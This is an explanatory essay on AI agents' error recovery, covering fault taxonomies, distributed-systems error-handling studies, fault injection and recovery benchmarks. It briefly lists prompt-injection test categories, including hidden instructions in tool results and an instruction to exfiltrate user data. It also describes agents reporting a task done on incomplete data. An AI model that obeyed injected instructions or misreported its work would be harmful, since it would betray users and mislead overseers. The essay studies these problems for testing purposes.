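# Whether AI agents fail disproportionately when recovering from errors

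## Error recovery in AI agents and what "disproportionately" could mean

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and deciding on its next step. The tools may be a database, a web browser, a mail server or a command line, and they sometimes time out, deny access, return wrong data or stop halfway through a job. Error recovery is everything the agent does after a tool fails or the agent itself takes a wrong step, until the run ends. Some researchers suspect that agents are weakest at this, and that an agent that does well while its tools work will do much worse once they fail. There is a precedent in conventional software, where one study of distributed systems traced 92% of catastrophic failures to errors that the software had handled badly. Whether the suspicion is right about agents depends a good deal on what "disproportionately" means.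 The word can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### How an agent meets an error

Suppose an agent has to total last month's sales from a company database and email the figure to a manager. The model cannot access the database directly, so it writes a tool call, a short text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a query on the sales table. The harness, the software around the model, runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and writes its next step, which may be another call or a final answer. If nothing goes wrong, the job takes two calls, one query and one email. The full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results is called the trajectory.

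Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop as aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τₜ). Here g is the goal, τₜ is the trajectory up to step t, and π is the agent's policy, which uses both to assign probabilities to possible next actions. The tilde means that the next action, aₜ₊₁, is drawn at random from those probabilities. The same agent can therefore take different paths on the same task, which makes it harder to tell afterwards how much an error harmed the result.

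In an ordinary program, a query timeout would trigger code that a programmer had written for the case. In the agent loop, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes it, the failure reaches the model only as text in the history. The paper calls the first request that contains a failed result the decision step. At this step the model can repeat the call, change the arguments, call something else or answer in words. Recovery depends entirely on how the model interprets the text, unless the harness has its own handler. Some harnesses do have one. For example, LangChain, a framework for building agents, offers a component that retries failed tools.

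The query might instead return only half the rows and no error text. The model then adds up what it has, emails a total far below the true one, and ends the run with a message that the job is done.

### Faults, mistakes, error messages and failed runs

Engineers had standard terms for such events long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a service departs from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. These form a chain because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. For example, the database's failure to answer in time is a fault for the agent, and if the agent then emails the wrong total, that failure is a fault for the manager who uses the total to plan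 next month's stock.

Research on agents uses these words more loosely. Duan and colleagues, for example, use "error" for misread instructions, wrong tool calls and pointless repetition, all of which are the agent's own doing. A simpler division suits agents better, with "fault" meaning something that goes wrong in the tools or environment and "mistake" meaning a wrong step by the agent, such as querying the wrong month. "Error" covers both.

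Error messages are also distinct from faults, since an agent's own mistakes produce messages and faults may produce none. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 calls that relied on a false assumption about the environment, most often that a file, module or symbol existed. Each call returned an error, although the tools were working correctly. A lack of error messages doesn't mean that the work went well, either. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet model had four observed failures in 1,170 tool calls, yet it passed a much lower share of the tasks than that record would suggest. A call can succeed and still return incomplete data, apply the wrong filter or do something the user never wanted.

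A failed run, finally, is one that ends without reaching the goal. Plenty of runs meet an error message and succeed anyway.

### Which response fits which fault

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built around two distinctions that determine how an agent should respond to a fault. The first is whether the fault is explicit, meaning it comes with an error message or a timeout, or implicit, meaning the tool returns a well-formed result whose content is wrong or incomplete. The second is whether the fault is transient or permanent, since a retry can clear only a transient fault. ToolMaze's explicit faults are web error codes. The transient ones are 503 (service temporarily unavailable) and 429 (too many requests), and the permanent ones are 403 (access forbidden) and 410 (tool permanently removed). Its implicit faults include results that contradict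 themselves, violate physics or lack required fields.

| Fault | In the sales example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | The query times out because the server is busy | Run the query again, perhaps after a pause |
| Explicit, permanent | The database refuses the agent's account access to the sales table | Use another source that the agent may read; if there is none, stop and tell the manager |
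| Implicit, transient | The query returns half the rows because a copy of the database is still catching up | Notice the shortfall, run the query again, check the new count |
| Implicit, permanent | The query always returns half the rows because the table omits a region | Notice the shortfall, find the missing region elsewhere; if that is impossible, report that no reliable total exists |

The agent does not see the left-hand column. A single timeout looks the same whether the server is busy for a minute or permanently gone, so a retry is partly a test. Avižienis and colleagues note that if an error recurs, the fault behind it is not intermittent. With implicit faults, the same test can mislead, because getting the same half of the rows twice looks like confirmation that the result is complete.

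Retrying also has to be safe. Repeating a query does no harm, but if the email call times out, a second attempt may send the manager a duplicate. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout alone does not show that an operation with outside effects failed. They also add a category that the table lacks, the fixable error, whose message states what the agent must change ("old_string must not be empty"). The agent then has to correct the call, because repeating it unchanged would produce the same error.

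Implicit faults also occur without anyone planting them. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes agents working on ServiceNow, a platform for running company IT and office processes, where an administrator can act as another user. The agents found what looked like the right address for this operation and got back code 200, the standard sign of success. But the switch never took effect because it depended on browser cookies that the agents did not have, and none of them found the workaround.

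### The stages of recovery

Recovery has five stages: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, choosing a response, repairing any damage the error has already done, and reporting what happened. An agent can do well at one stage and badly at another. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) therefore scores noticing, changing plan, recovering and repeating separately. An ordinary benchmark gives a zero both to an agent that never noticed the problem and to one that noticed it but found no way around it, though the two need different remedies.

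Diagnosis deserves its own stage because a recovery action that would be sensible for one cause won't fix an error with a different cause. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) calls this the recovery-mismatch problem. For example, a retry can help with a timeout but not with stale data. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, also recommends classifying a failure before taking any recovery action.

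People often forget the repair stage. If the sales agent discovers the missing rows after it has sent the email, a corrected query fixes the agent's own total, but the wrong figure is still in the manager's inbox. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares this to distributed transactions, where restoring local state doesn't undo effects elsewhere, and adds that agent frameworks often keep no record of which external effects have already happened. The sales agent would have to send the manager a correction that explains what went wrong.

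In real trajectories, the stages of recovery can be hard to separate. Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors in runs on web and desktop tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. In 172 of those cases, the record showed no sign that the agent had recognised the error. One agent, for example, kept switching between two product pages, learned nothing new, and then picked the right product. Recovering from errors also doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the task. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, 60.0% succeeded when the agent had recovered from every annotated error, compared with 20.6% when it had recovered from none and 18.0% when it had recovered from only some. This comparison doesn't establish how much recovery itself contributed to success, because a hard task may both produce errors that are difficult to recover from and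 fail for other reasons.

### Three claims

"Agents fail disproportionately when recovering from errors" can mean that failures are concentrated in runs with an error (concentration). It can also mean that errors lower the success rate more than they have to, so a better agent would have succeeded in some of the failed runs (avoidable loss). Or it can be a claim about causes, that agents recover poorly because they were trained too little in it (undertraining).

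In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, errors occur in 300. Of those 300 runs, 40% fail, compared with 10% of the 700 runs without errors.

| | Runs | Failed | Unavoidable failures | Avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 700 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Runs with an error | 300 | 120 | 45 | 75 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 190 | 45 | 145 |

The runs with an error make up 30% of all runs and account for 120 of the 190 failures, or 63%. Concentration is their share of failures divided by their share of runs, which is 2.1 here. A value of 1 would mean that failures are equally common in runs with and without an error.

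Suppose that no agent could have avoided 45 of the 120 failures, say because the database was down all day and no other source had the figures. Runs with an error then account for 75 of the 145 avoidable failures, or 52%. That share still overstates the effect of weak recovery, because some of those 75 runs would have failed anyway. Excluding the 45 unavoidable failures leaves 255 runs with an error, and about 25 of them would fail at the 10% rate seen in runs without one. Weak recovery then accounts for about 50 failures, roughly a quarter of the original 190, and only if the runs that met errors were otherwise no harder than the rest.

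Evidence on concentration is mixed. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. But the count includes calls to tools that do not exist, and a model that misunderstands its tools will make such calls and also fail because of the misunderstanding. By contrast, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on ServiceNow, errors occurred at comparable rates in successful and failed tasks, and concludes that the agent generally recovers from individual failed calls. That comparison measures errors as a share of all calls rather than counting the runs that had an error, and it would miss a false success like the user switch.

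In *StateMirror*, invalid calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 43.9% of all runs, which gives a concentration of about 1.06. The highest possible value in this sample is only about 1.24, because the measure cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall failure rate. Shan and colleagues kept one run per software issue and outcome, which left a sample in which 81% of runs had failed. Roughly 86% of runs with an invalid call failed, compared with 77% of the rest. The difference is real but modest, and it concerns the agent's mistakes, so it provides little evidence about faults in the tools.

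Concentration can be high even when there is no avoidable loss. Long tasks involve more calls, so they are more likely to meet a fault, and they also fail more often for ordinary reasons. If the 300 runs in the example were the hard ones, 40% of them might have failed even with perfect tools, and the figure of 2.1 would not be evidence that the agent recovers poorly.

Errors can also cause many failures without raising concentration above 1. Suppose 300 simple jobs rely on an unreliable database and would fail 4% of the time if it worked, while hard jobs use reliable tools and fail 20% of the time. If every simple job hits a timeout and their failure rate rises to 20%, concentration is exactly 1. Yet 48 of the 60 failures among the simple jobs come from timeouts that a second attempt might have cleared.

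Measuring avoidable loss requires running the same tasks with and without the fault. The recovery gap is the drop in success between the two, judged against ordinary variation between runs. That variation is large. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The measurement also depends on which losses count as unavoidable, which is partly a scoring decision. Zhu and colleagues count a run as a success if the agent stops and says why when no other path exists. Under that rule, the 45 hopeless runs would divide into successes, where the agent told the manager that it had no figure, and avoidable failures, where it sent an invented one.

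Undertraining is one possible explanation for the gap. Lewandowska, in *Beyond Success Rate*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that developers mostly fine-tune tool-using models on records of successful runs, which do not teach a model how to handle failure. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that recovery may need targeted training. But a gap can have other causes, such as an uninformative error message or a harness that ends the run before the agent can try another route. Woo and colleagues found that the same feedback about a failed call can lead to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation, with no change to the model's weights. Undertraining can also exist without a visible gap. If the harness automatically retries every timeout, a model that never learned to retry will look robust until someone moves it to a harness that does not.

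## Error-handling code and catastrophic outages in distributed systems

In languages such as Java, a programmer puts an operation that might fail inside a "try" block and the response to a failure inside a "catch" block, also called an error handler. When the operation fails, it throws an exception, an object that describes the problem, and the program jumps to the handler. Handlers seldom run, so a bug in one can stay hidden until a failure triggers the handler. The best-known evidence that such bugs matter comes from distributed systems, which spread data and computation over many machines.

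### What the 92% refers to

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 failures in five widely used distributed systems: the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the file system HDFS, and MapReduce, which runs large computations. Their developers had built all five to survive the loss of individual machines. The researchers drew the failures at random from high-priority bug tracker tickets dated 2010 or later. They excluded tickets that the same person had reported and fixed, since those probably came from testing. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on its cause, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

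A failure counted as catastrophic if it kept all or most users from their normal access to the system. In practice, either the whole cluster went down or hung, or all or most of the users' data disappeared. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, including 21 in HBase and only two in Cassandra. In 44 of the 48 (92%), an initial fault produced a non-fatal error, which the software explicitly signalled by throwing an exception or returning an error code, but then handled incorrectly.

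In all but one case, the programmers' code checked for the error but then handled it incorrectly.

| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of the 48 catastrophes |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| It caught too broad a class of exceptions and shut the system down | 8% |
| It contained a "TODO" note where the response should have been | 2% |
| It had a system-specific bug that any test running the handler would have exposed | 23% |
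| It had a complex bug, in a scenario the developers had not anticipated | 34% |

Yuan and colleagues call the ignored errors, the excessive shutdowns and the "TODO" notes trivial mistakes, because a reviewer could spot them without knowing the system. Together with the bugs that any test would have exposed, they account for 58% of the catastrophes. In one of the complex bugs, a client machine with faulty memory reported that nearly every block of data it read from HDFS was corrupt. The central server marked the blocks as unrecoverable without checking the stored copies, so every other user lost them too.

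Wrong error handling was involved in only 25% of the 150 failures that were not catastrophic, compared with 92% of the catastrophic ones. This difference matters more than the 92% itself, because a similar rate among all failures would mean that bad error handling had no particular link to catastrophes. About 54% of the failures with bad error handling were catastrophic, against about 3% of the rest. The sample is small, and a standard 95% confidence interval around the 92% runs from roughly 80% to 97%, but even the low end is far above 25%.

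### An almost empty handler, and a tool for finding others

HBase stores each table in pieces called regions and splits a region in two once it grows past a certain size. In one of the catastrophic failures, HBase removed the old region's entry from its catalogue and then started the split. The underlying file system was unreliable, and the split failed with an exception. The handler only logged "split failed", and the program carried on. The old region was now missing from the catalogue and the new ones didn't exist, so users lost data. The developers fixed the bug by adding a line to the handler that retried the split.

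In the "TODO" case, from MapReduce, the error handler ran only when the program that allocates the cluster's resources restarted, which was rare. The handler logged a shutdown but left processes running, so one user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill them.

Mistakes this simple follow patterns that a program can search for. Yuan and colleagues built a static checker, a tool that examines code without running it, and called it Aspirator. It goes through compiled Java code, finds each instruction that can throw an exception, and looks up the handler that would catch it. It then issues a warning in any of three cases:

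- The handler is empty or only writes to a log.
- The handler's comments contain "TODO" or "FIXME".
- The handler catches a broad class of exceptions and shuts the program down.

An empty handler is sometimes harmless. For instance, Aspirator gives no warning when the next lines check whether the operation produced a value. The researchers also switched off warnings about missing files and about errors during shutdown, most of which were unimportant.

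Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. They reported 171 findings to developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70 and rejected 17. The 143 fixed or confirmed findings are good evidence that the problem was real, especially as most of these systems already used other checkers. The researchers estimate that the tool could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems they had sampled. Even so, the 500 bugs and bad practices amount to only 1.4% of the handlers examined.

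Some capable programmers left handlers empty because they believed the exception could never occur. Others didn't understand the exception, like the developer whose comment read "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Programmers under deadlines also put new features ahead of error handling. The researchers found five empty handlers even in Aspirator's own code. KV, a columnist for *ACM Queue*, said programmers neglect error handling largely because they would rather write the code that does the program's main job.

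### Later studies agree only in part

*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019) reports a much lower figure for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Liu, Lu and colleagues examined 112 high-severity incidents that software bugs had caused there over six months of 2018, and found that 31% involved faults that the software failed to detect or handled badly. Bugs caused only about 40% of all high-severity incidents, so these faults were involved in around one in eight of the total. Where error handlers contributed to an incident, 35% ignored the error, 35% over-reacted and 30% had bugs of their own.

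The 31% and 92% figures could both be correct. Some of the Azure incidents never affected outside customers, so the bar for inclusion was lower than "catastrophic". Microsoft also injects faults during testing, which probably removed some error-handling bugs before they could cause an incident. But the difference shows that the 92% figure doesn't apply to cloud software in general.

Work on retries supports the idea that recovery code gets little testing. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, analysed 70 retry bugs in widely used open-source systems. Of these, 36% concerned whether to retry, 33% when and how often to retry, and 31% how to retry without corrupting the program's state. In one case Hadoop, the project that includes HDFS and MapReduce, kept retrying after it was denied permission, because the permission error was wrapped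 in a more general exception and the code retried after every exception of that general type.

Almost 10% of the systems' unit tests, which check small pieces of code, called code that could trigger a retry. Only 0.1% to 0.5% deliberately caused a temporary error, so the tests rarely ran the retry code. But Stoica and colleagues found their cases by searching for words such as "retry", so their data can't be used to estimate what share of outages retry bugs cause.

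Retries can also cause an outage when every handler works as its programmer intended. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies overloads that continue after their original cause has gone. It gives the example of a database that can serve 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which can't keep up. If clients then resend the requests that time out, the retries add more load and can keep the system overloaded.

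The study covered 22 such failures at 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were of this type. Huang and colleagues therefore agree with Yuan and colleagues that recovery attempts play a large part in serious outages. They differ on the reason, because these failures have no single bug as their root cause. Aspirator would flag nothing in the clients' retry code, and a test of one client would pass.

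### How much of the 92% is selection?

A system built to survive faults rarely suffers a catastrophe unless its protection fails. Suppose such a system encounters 10,000 errors in a year and handles 9,990 of them correctly. Five of the ten it mishandles bring the whole system down, and nothing else does. Bad error handling then accounts for 100% of the catastrophes, even though the system handled 99.9% of errors correctly.

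Something like this must be true of real systems, even if the exact numbers are unknown. Amazon employees write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that resilience mechanisms prevent or mitigate the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Yuan and colleagues note that their study did not capture the many errors that software handles correctly. Without a count of those errors, nobody can calculate how concentrated failures are among operations that hit an error.

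The researchers' definition of a catastrophe strengthens the effect. In several of the systems, a master machine coordinates the others, and an optional feature replaces it automatically if it fails. When a master failed with this feature switched off, they did not count the failure as catastrophic, even though it probably affected every user. This was sensible because such a failure was an ordinary one that happened to strike the master. But the rule excluded catastrophes in which there was no automatic protection that could have gone wrong.

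Lorin Hochstein (2017), in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, suggests that once a system is reliable enough, most major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor incident or a component meant to improve reliability. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied 597 outages that happened despite widespread redundancy and traced many of them to incomplete detection of failures, faulty switching to a backup, or backups that also failed. Redundant systems go down only when the redundancy fails to prevent it, so this finding follows partly from studying only outages.

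The amount of error-handling code is a poor base rate because it doesn't measure how often that code runs or how much is at stake when it does. *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, by Chen, Dou and colleagues, found that about 7% of the code in twelve cloud systems throws exceptions or sits inside the blocks that deal with them. Comparing that 7% with the 92% of catastrophic failures traced to error handling would make error handling look more dangerous than the evidence supports.

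Calling the handler the cause is also partly a judgement, because each of the 44 catastrophes began with another fault that a different investigator might have blamed. Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, who analysed more than 2,000 Azure incidents, argue that a single root cause is not enough to capture everything that contributed.

Selection can explain why some safeguard failed before a catastrophe, but not why so many of the failed safeguards were so easy to fix. The 58% that simple testing or review could have caught are evidence of avoidable loss, whatever the base rate. Yuan and colleagues also cite a late-1980s study of IBM's MVS operating system in which the contrast is much weaker. Incorrect recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones, far below the 92% that Yuan and colleagues found.

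The results for Cassandra also hint that better error handlers help prevent catastrophic failures. Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler of the nine systems that Aspirator checked, and the lowest rate of catastrophic failures among the five in the original sample. However, it also has no master machine whose loss could stop the whole system, which may explain part of its low failure rate.

### Do the same reasons apply to agents?

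Error handlers can be expected to be bad because recovery code runs rarely, developers test it little, it starts from unusual states, and it is the last defence. Each of these reasons is only partly true for agents.

In distributed systems, code that runs often seems to be more reliable. Gunawi, Do and colleagues studied 3,655 important issues in six systems for *What Bugs Live in the Cloud?* (2015) and concluded that the code for reading and writing data tends to be robust because users exercise it continuously. Bugs linger in recovery and start-up code, which runs rarely. Coding agents, by contrast, encounter errors often. Nearly half of the runs that Shan and colleagues sampled contained at least one invalid call. In one task described in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), an agent using GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors over 36 actions and failed, while one using Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task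 without any.

Agents have also become better at recovering from some errors. In an early study of coding agents, 23.4% of GPT-4's failures involved a loop of failed edits. *RepoLaunch* (2026) puts the figure below 4% for recent models, although it used different tasks. But failed edits are common, and an agent that can fix its own syntax may still have little experience of losing access to a database halfway through an update. Frequent errors improve conventional software only because users report the bugs and developers fix them. Similarly, encountering errors makes an agent better at recovery only if its developers use those runs to improve it.

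The premise that agents' error recovery is rarely tested was stronger in mid-2025, when the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) noted that no concrete benchmark measured whether agents could recover from their own mistakes or fix injected ones. Researchers have since built tests of recovery, including ToolMaze. Ordinary coding benchmarks also test recovery by accident whenever an agent's code fails to run. This is more testing than retry code gets from most unit tests, but it mainly covers errors that arise in coding.

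Language models have an advantage over conventional error-handling code in unusual states, but also a disadvantage. In Yuan and colleagues' sample of 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event to trigger them, and the order usually mattered. A programmer can't write a specific response to a combination of events they don't foresee, whereas a language model can at least read an unfamiliar error message and try something sensible. But the model's response is much less predictable. Of the 198 failures, 74% were certain to occur given the right sequence of events, so a developer could reproduce them and check the fix. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same agent on the same task often end in different states, so one successful recovery is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

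A model's weak response to an error may matter much more in some systems than in others, because the model is not always the last defence. A harness can retry a call, a database can reject a dangerous change, and a person can review an email before it goes out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with 29,000 runs of multi-agent systems, in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy completed only about 3%. In the flat teams, the right information could arrive by another route.

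A more basic difference is that an agent has no separate error handler. In HBase, the code that split a region could be correct while the handler next to it did nothing. In an agent, the same model writes the query and decides what to do when the query fails, so an improvement in its general ability may well help with both. The model could still be worse at recovery than at ordinary work, but researchers would have to show this from its behaviour, because it contains no error-handling code that a tool like Aspirator could scan.

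The 92% also concerns errors that the software signalled explicitly. *Failure as a Process (2026)* examined 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents and found that most failures stemmed from something the agent wrongly believed or did not know. These failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible. A study of how programs respond to reported errors provides little evidence about failures of this kind.

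The analogy fits the harness much better than the model, because a harness is conventional software with its own error handlers. Suppose the harness in the sales example starts with an empty list of rows, runs the query, and only logs a timeout if one occurs. It then passes the empty list to the model, which reports that the company sold nothing last month. The harness has turned an explicit fault into an implicit one, so the model had no fair chance to recover. Developers could check for this kind of handler, which Aspirator's first rule describes, before attributing the failure to the model.

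Yuan and colleagues' testing method is the most useful part of their study to apply to AI agents. They recommend starting from the error handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it, because ordinary tests may never produce the rare state in which it runs. Testers can apply this to agents by deliberately causing a fault and observing the response. The finding that 92% of the catastrophic failures studied came from mishandling non-fatal errors is a reason to run such tests, particularly where a bad response could do serious damage, but it can't be used to predict their results. An agent might handle nearly every error well, yet most of its worst failures could still come from the few it handled badly.

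## How faults are injected and recovery is measured

Fault injection means testing a system by deliberately introducing faults. To measure a recovery gap, researchers need to compare runs of the same task with and without a fault. They can't control when real faults occur or which tasks they affect, but they can inject a fault at the same call in a hundred runs and leave another hundred runs fault-free.

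### Origins in conventional software

Engineers injected faults into conventional software long before they did so with AI agents. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes the method as a way to anticipate the worst outcomes that faulty software could cause. A tester can add bugs to a program's own code or falsify what the program receives from outside. LFI, a tool by Marinescu, Banabic and Candea, takes the second approach. It returns error codes at the boundary between a program and the shared libraries it calls, and it found 11 serious, previously unreported bugs in programs such as Git and the MySQL database. Fault injection for agents works at a similar boundary, between the agent and the tools it calls.

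Netflix injects faults into its live service. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain in *Chaos Engineering* that an experiment should start from a measure of normal service. Netflix uses the number of users who start a video each second. Engineers might make the service that stores viewers' bookmarks fail for a small share of users, then check whether these users start about as many videos as a control group.

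Choosing faults at random works poorly when only a combination of them does damage. Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a correct outcome and works backwards through everything that produced it. Suppose a user's list of films came from a cache. The tester makes the cache fail and finds that a slower service compiled the list instead. A cache failure alone needs no further testing, so the next experiment also disables part of the slower route. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to the request that loads Netflix's opening screen, which had roughly 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of faults. Just under 200 experiments covered these combinations and found 11 new critical failures.

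If a sales agent can get its figures from either a database or a finance spreadsheet, blocking only the database tests whether the agent finds the spreadsheet. Blocking both sources tests whether it reports that it has no figure.

### The procedure for agents

Most fault-injection tests of agents follow roughly the same steps:

1. The agent makes a tool call, and a layer of software between the agent and its tools intercepts it.
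2. The layer compares the call with a fault plan. An entry in the plan names a tool, and may also specify which call to that tool, a pattern in the arguments or a probability.
3. If no entry matches, the layer runs the tool and returns the real result.
4. If an entry matches, the layer returns a faulty response, which may be a fixed error message or the real result with something changed.
5. A persistence rule determines whether the fault also affects later matching calls.
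6. The layer records every call, the tool's real result and the response that the agent received.
7. When the run ends, a grader compares the final state of the environment with the goal.

A short fault plan for the sales example could have four entries, each for a separate test:

| Matching call | Agent receives | Does the real tool run? | Persistence | State that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sales query | Timeout message | No | Once | One email with the right total |
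| Any sales query | "Access forbidden" | No | Every time | One email saying that no figure is available |
| First sales query | Half the rows, no error | Yes | Once | One email with the right total |
| First email | Timeout message | Yes, the email goes out | Once | One email with the right total, no duplicate |

The third column matters most for the email, because a retry is safe only if the first attempt never went out. In this plan the first attempt did go out, although the tool reported a timeout. A tester can also do the reverse: *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool still reports success.

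The injection layer also needs testing. Before collecting data, Kraishan checked on every task that clean runs received no faults, that each fault fired exactly once, and that corrupting a result did not change the underlying state.

Some plans inject faults at random, with a set probability per call, instead of at fixed points. This gives more variety but affects long tasks more. If each call has a 20% chance of a fault, a task with n calls has a 1 − 0.8ⁿ chance of at least one, which is 36% for two calls and 89% for ten. Success rates could therefore drop more on long tasks even if the agent handled each fault equally well. The benchmark in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* uses a per-step fault rate of this kind.

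The test software can also keep faults from reaching the model. The pseudocode in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects a fault into 20% of calls, but the wrapper makes up to three attempts of its own, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the injected faults, so the agent receives an error on about 2% of its calls. A high score under these settings would be weak evidence that the model itself can recover.

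### Combining faults with repetition and rewording

In ordinary use, an agent has to handle differently worded requests as well as faults, and it has to succeed every time rather than once. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines these demands in a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. Here ε is how heavily the tester rewords the task, and λ is the level of injected faults. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

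Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The 1,280 runs used k = 2 and two fault levels, 0 and 0.2. At 0.2, the settings inject faults into 17.5% of calls. These faults include timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, renamed fields and stale data. The grader checks the final state, such as whether a flight booking is confirmed in the right passenger's name.

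Rewording clearly lowered Gemini's success rate, from 96.9% of runs with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording tested. Gupta gives 84.0% for rewording and faults together. Faults alone seem to have had a much smaller effect. In separate tests of fault types, success was 96.25% with a mixture of faults, 98.75% with timeouts only, 97.5% with partial responses only and 93.75% with rate limits only. Each of these four figures comes from 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is 79 successes against 75, which could easily be chance.

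Gupta also reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 points for a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and by 10.0 points for a Reflexion agent, which also writes reflections on its failures. These drops are hard to reconcile with the 96.25%, and they are identical to the drops Gupta reports for rewording, so they may be the same numbers under another label. The 96.9% is probably not a fault-free baseline either, because it corresponds to 155 of 160 runs, and 160 is the number of runs with the original wording at both fault levels combined. The surface is useful for designing tests, but this experiment provides little evidence of a recovery gap.

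### Replaying a run with one response changed

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers repeat the exact fault after which an agent failed and check whether a fix works. It works with any tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

AgentCheck first runs the agent with its real tools and saves every response, indexed by the call's tool name, arguments and position. It then runs the agent again on the same task. Calls that match the first run get the saved responses, except that AgentCheck changes one response to inject a fault. New calls go to the real tools. The developer can add a fix, such as an automatic retry, and run the task a third time with the same fault. AgentCheck confirms the fix if every check that failed in the second run now passes.

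The tool comes with 120 test scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Mazumder and Lia ran them on five agents, and the numbers in brackets are the average passes out of ten:

| Category | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout (8.6), server error (9.4), permission denied (8.8), renamed field (10.0) |
| Data quality | Stale data (5.0), contradictory results (5.2), answer to a different question (4.6), empty result (4.2) |
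| Security | Hidden instructions in a result (10.0), malicious tool description (9.2), false claim (9.8), instruction to send user data to an attacker (7.8) |

Total scores ranged from 77 for an agent using Llama 3.3 to 105 for one using DeepSeek V4 Pro. All five agents did worst on data quality. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, 1.21 billion. Three agents presented it as current, although the result included the year. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

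An automatic retry raised the Llama agent's passes from three to ten on both timeouts and permission denials, and from five to ten on server errors. On stale data, where there was no error to trigger a retry, passes went from four to three. The permission result is misleading because the fault affects only one call, so a retry clears what would normally be a permanent fault. The retry also ran in the software around the model, so the model itself did not get better at recovering.

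*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) is a public dataset of 6,800 tasks with simulated tools and written fault plans. The same random seed always produces the same faults. Its metrics include S(k), the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k tool calls, so an agent can't improve its score by retrying without limit. The published baselines are three simple scripts rather than language models, so their 25% success rate doesn't show how well agents recover.

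### Faults that never fire, or can't be noticed in time

A planned fault has no effect if the agent never makes the call that would trigger it. *Evaluating Distortion in Fault Injection Experiments* (Van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum, 2014) examines the same problem in conventional programs. The paper's tests of the compression program gzip reached only 43.0% of its code, against 74.1% for similar tests of bzip2. The code that tests miss is often error-handling code, so the faults that fire aren't a random sample of those planned.

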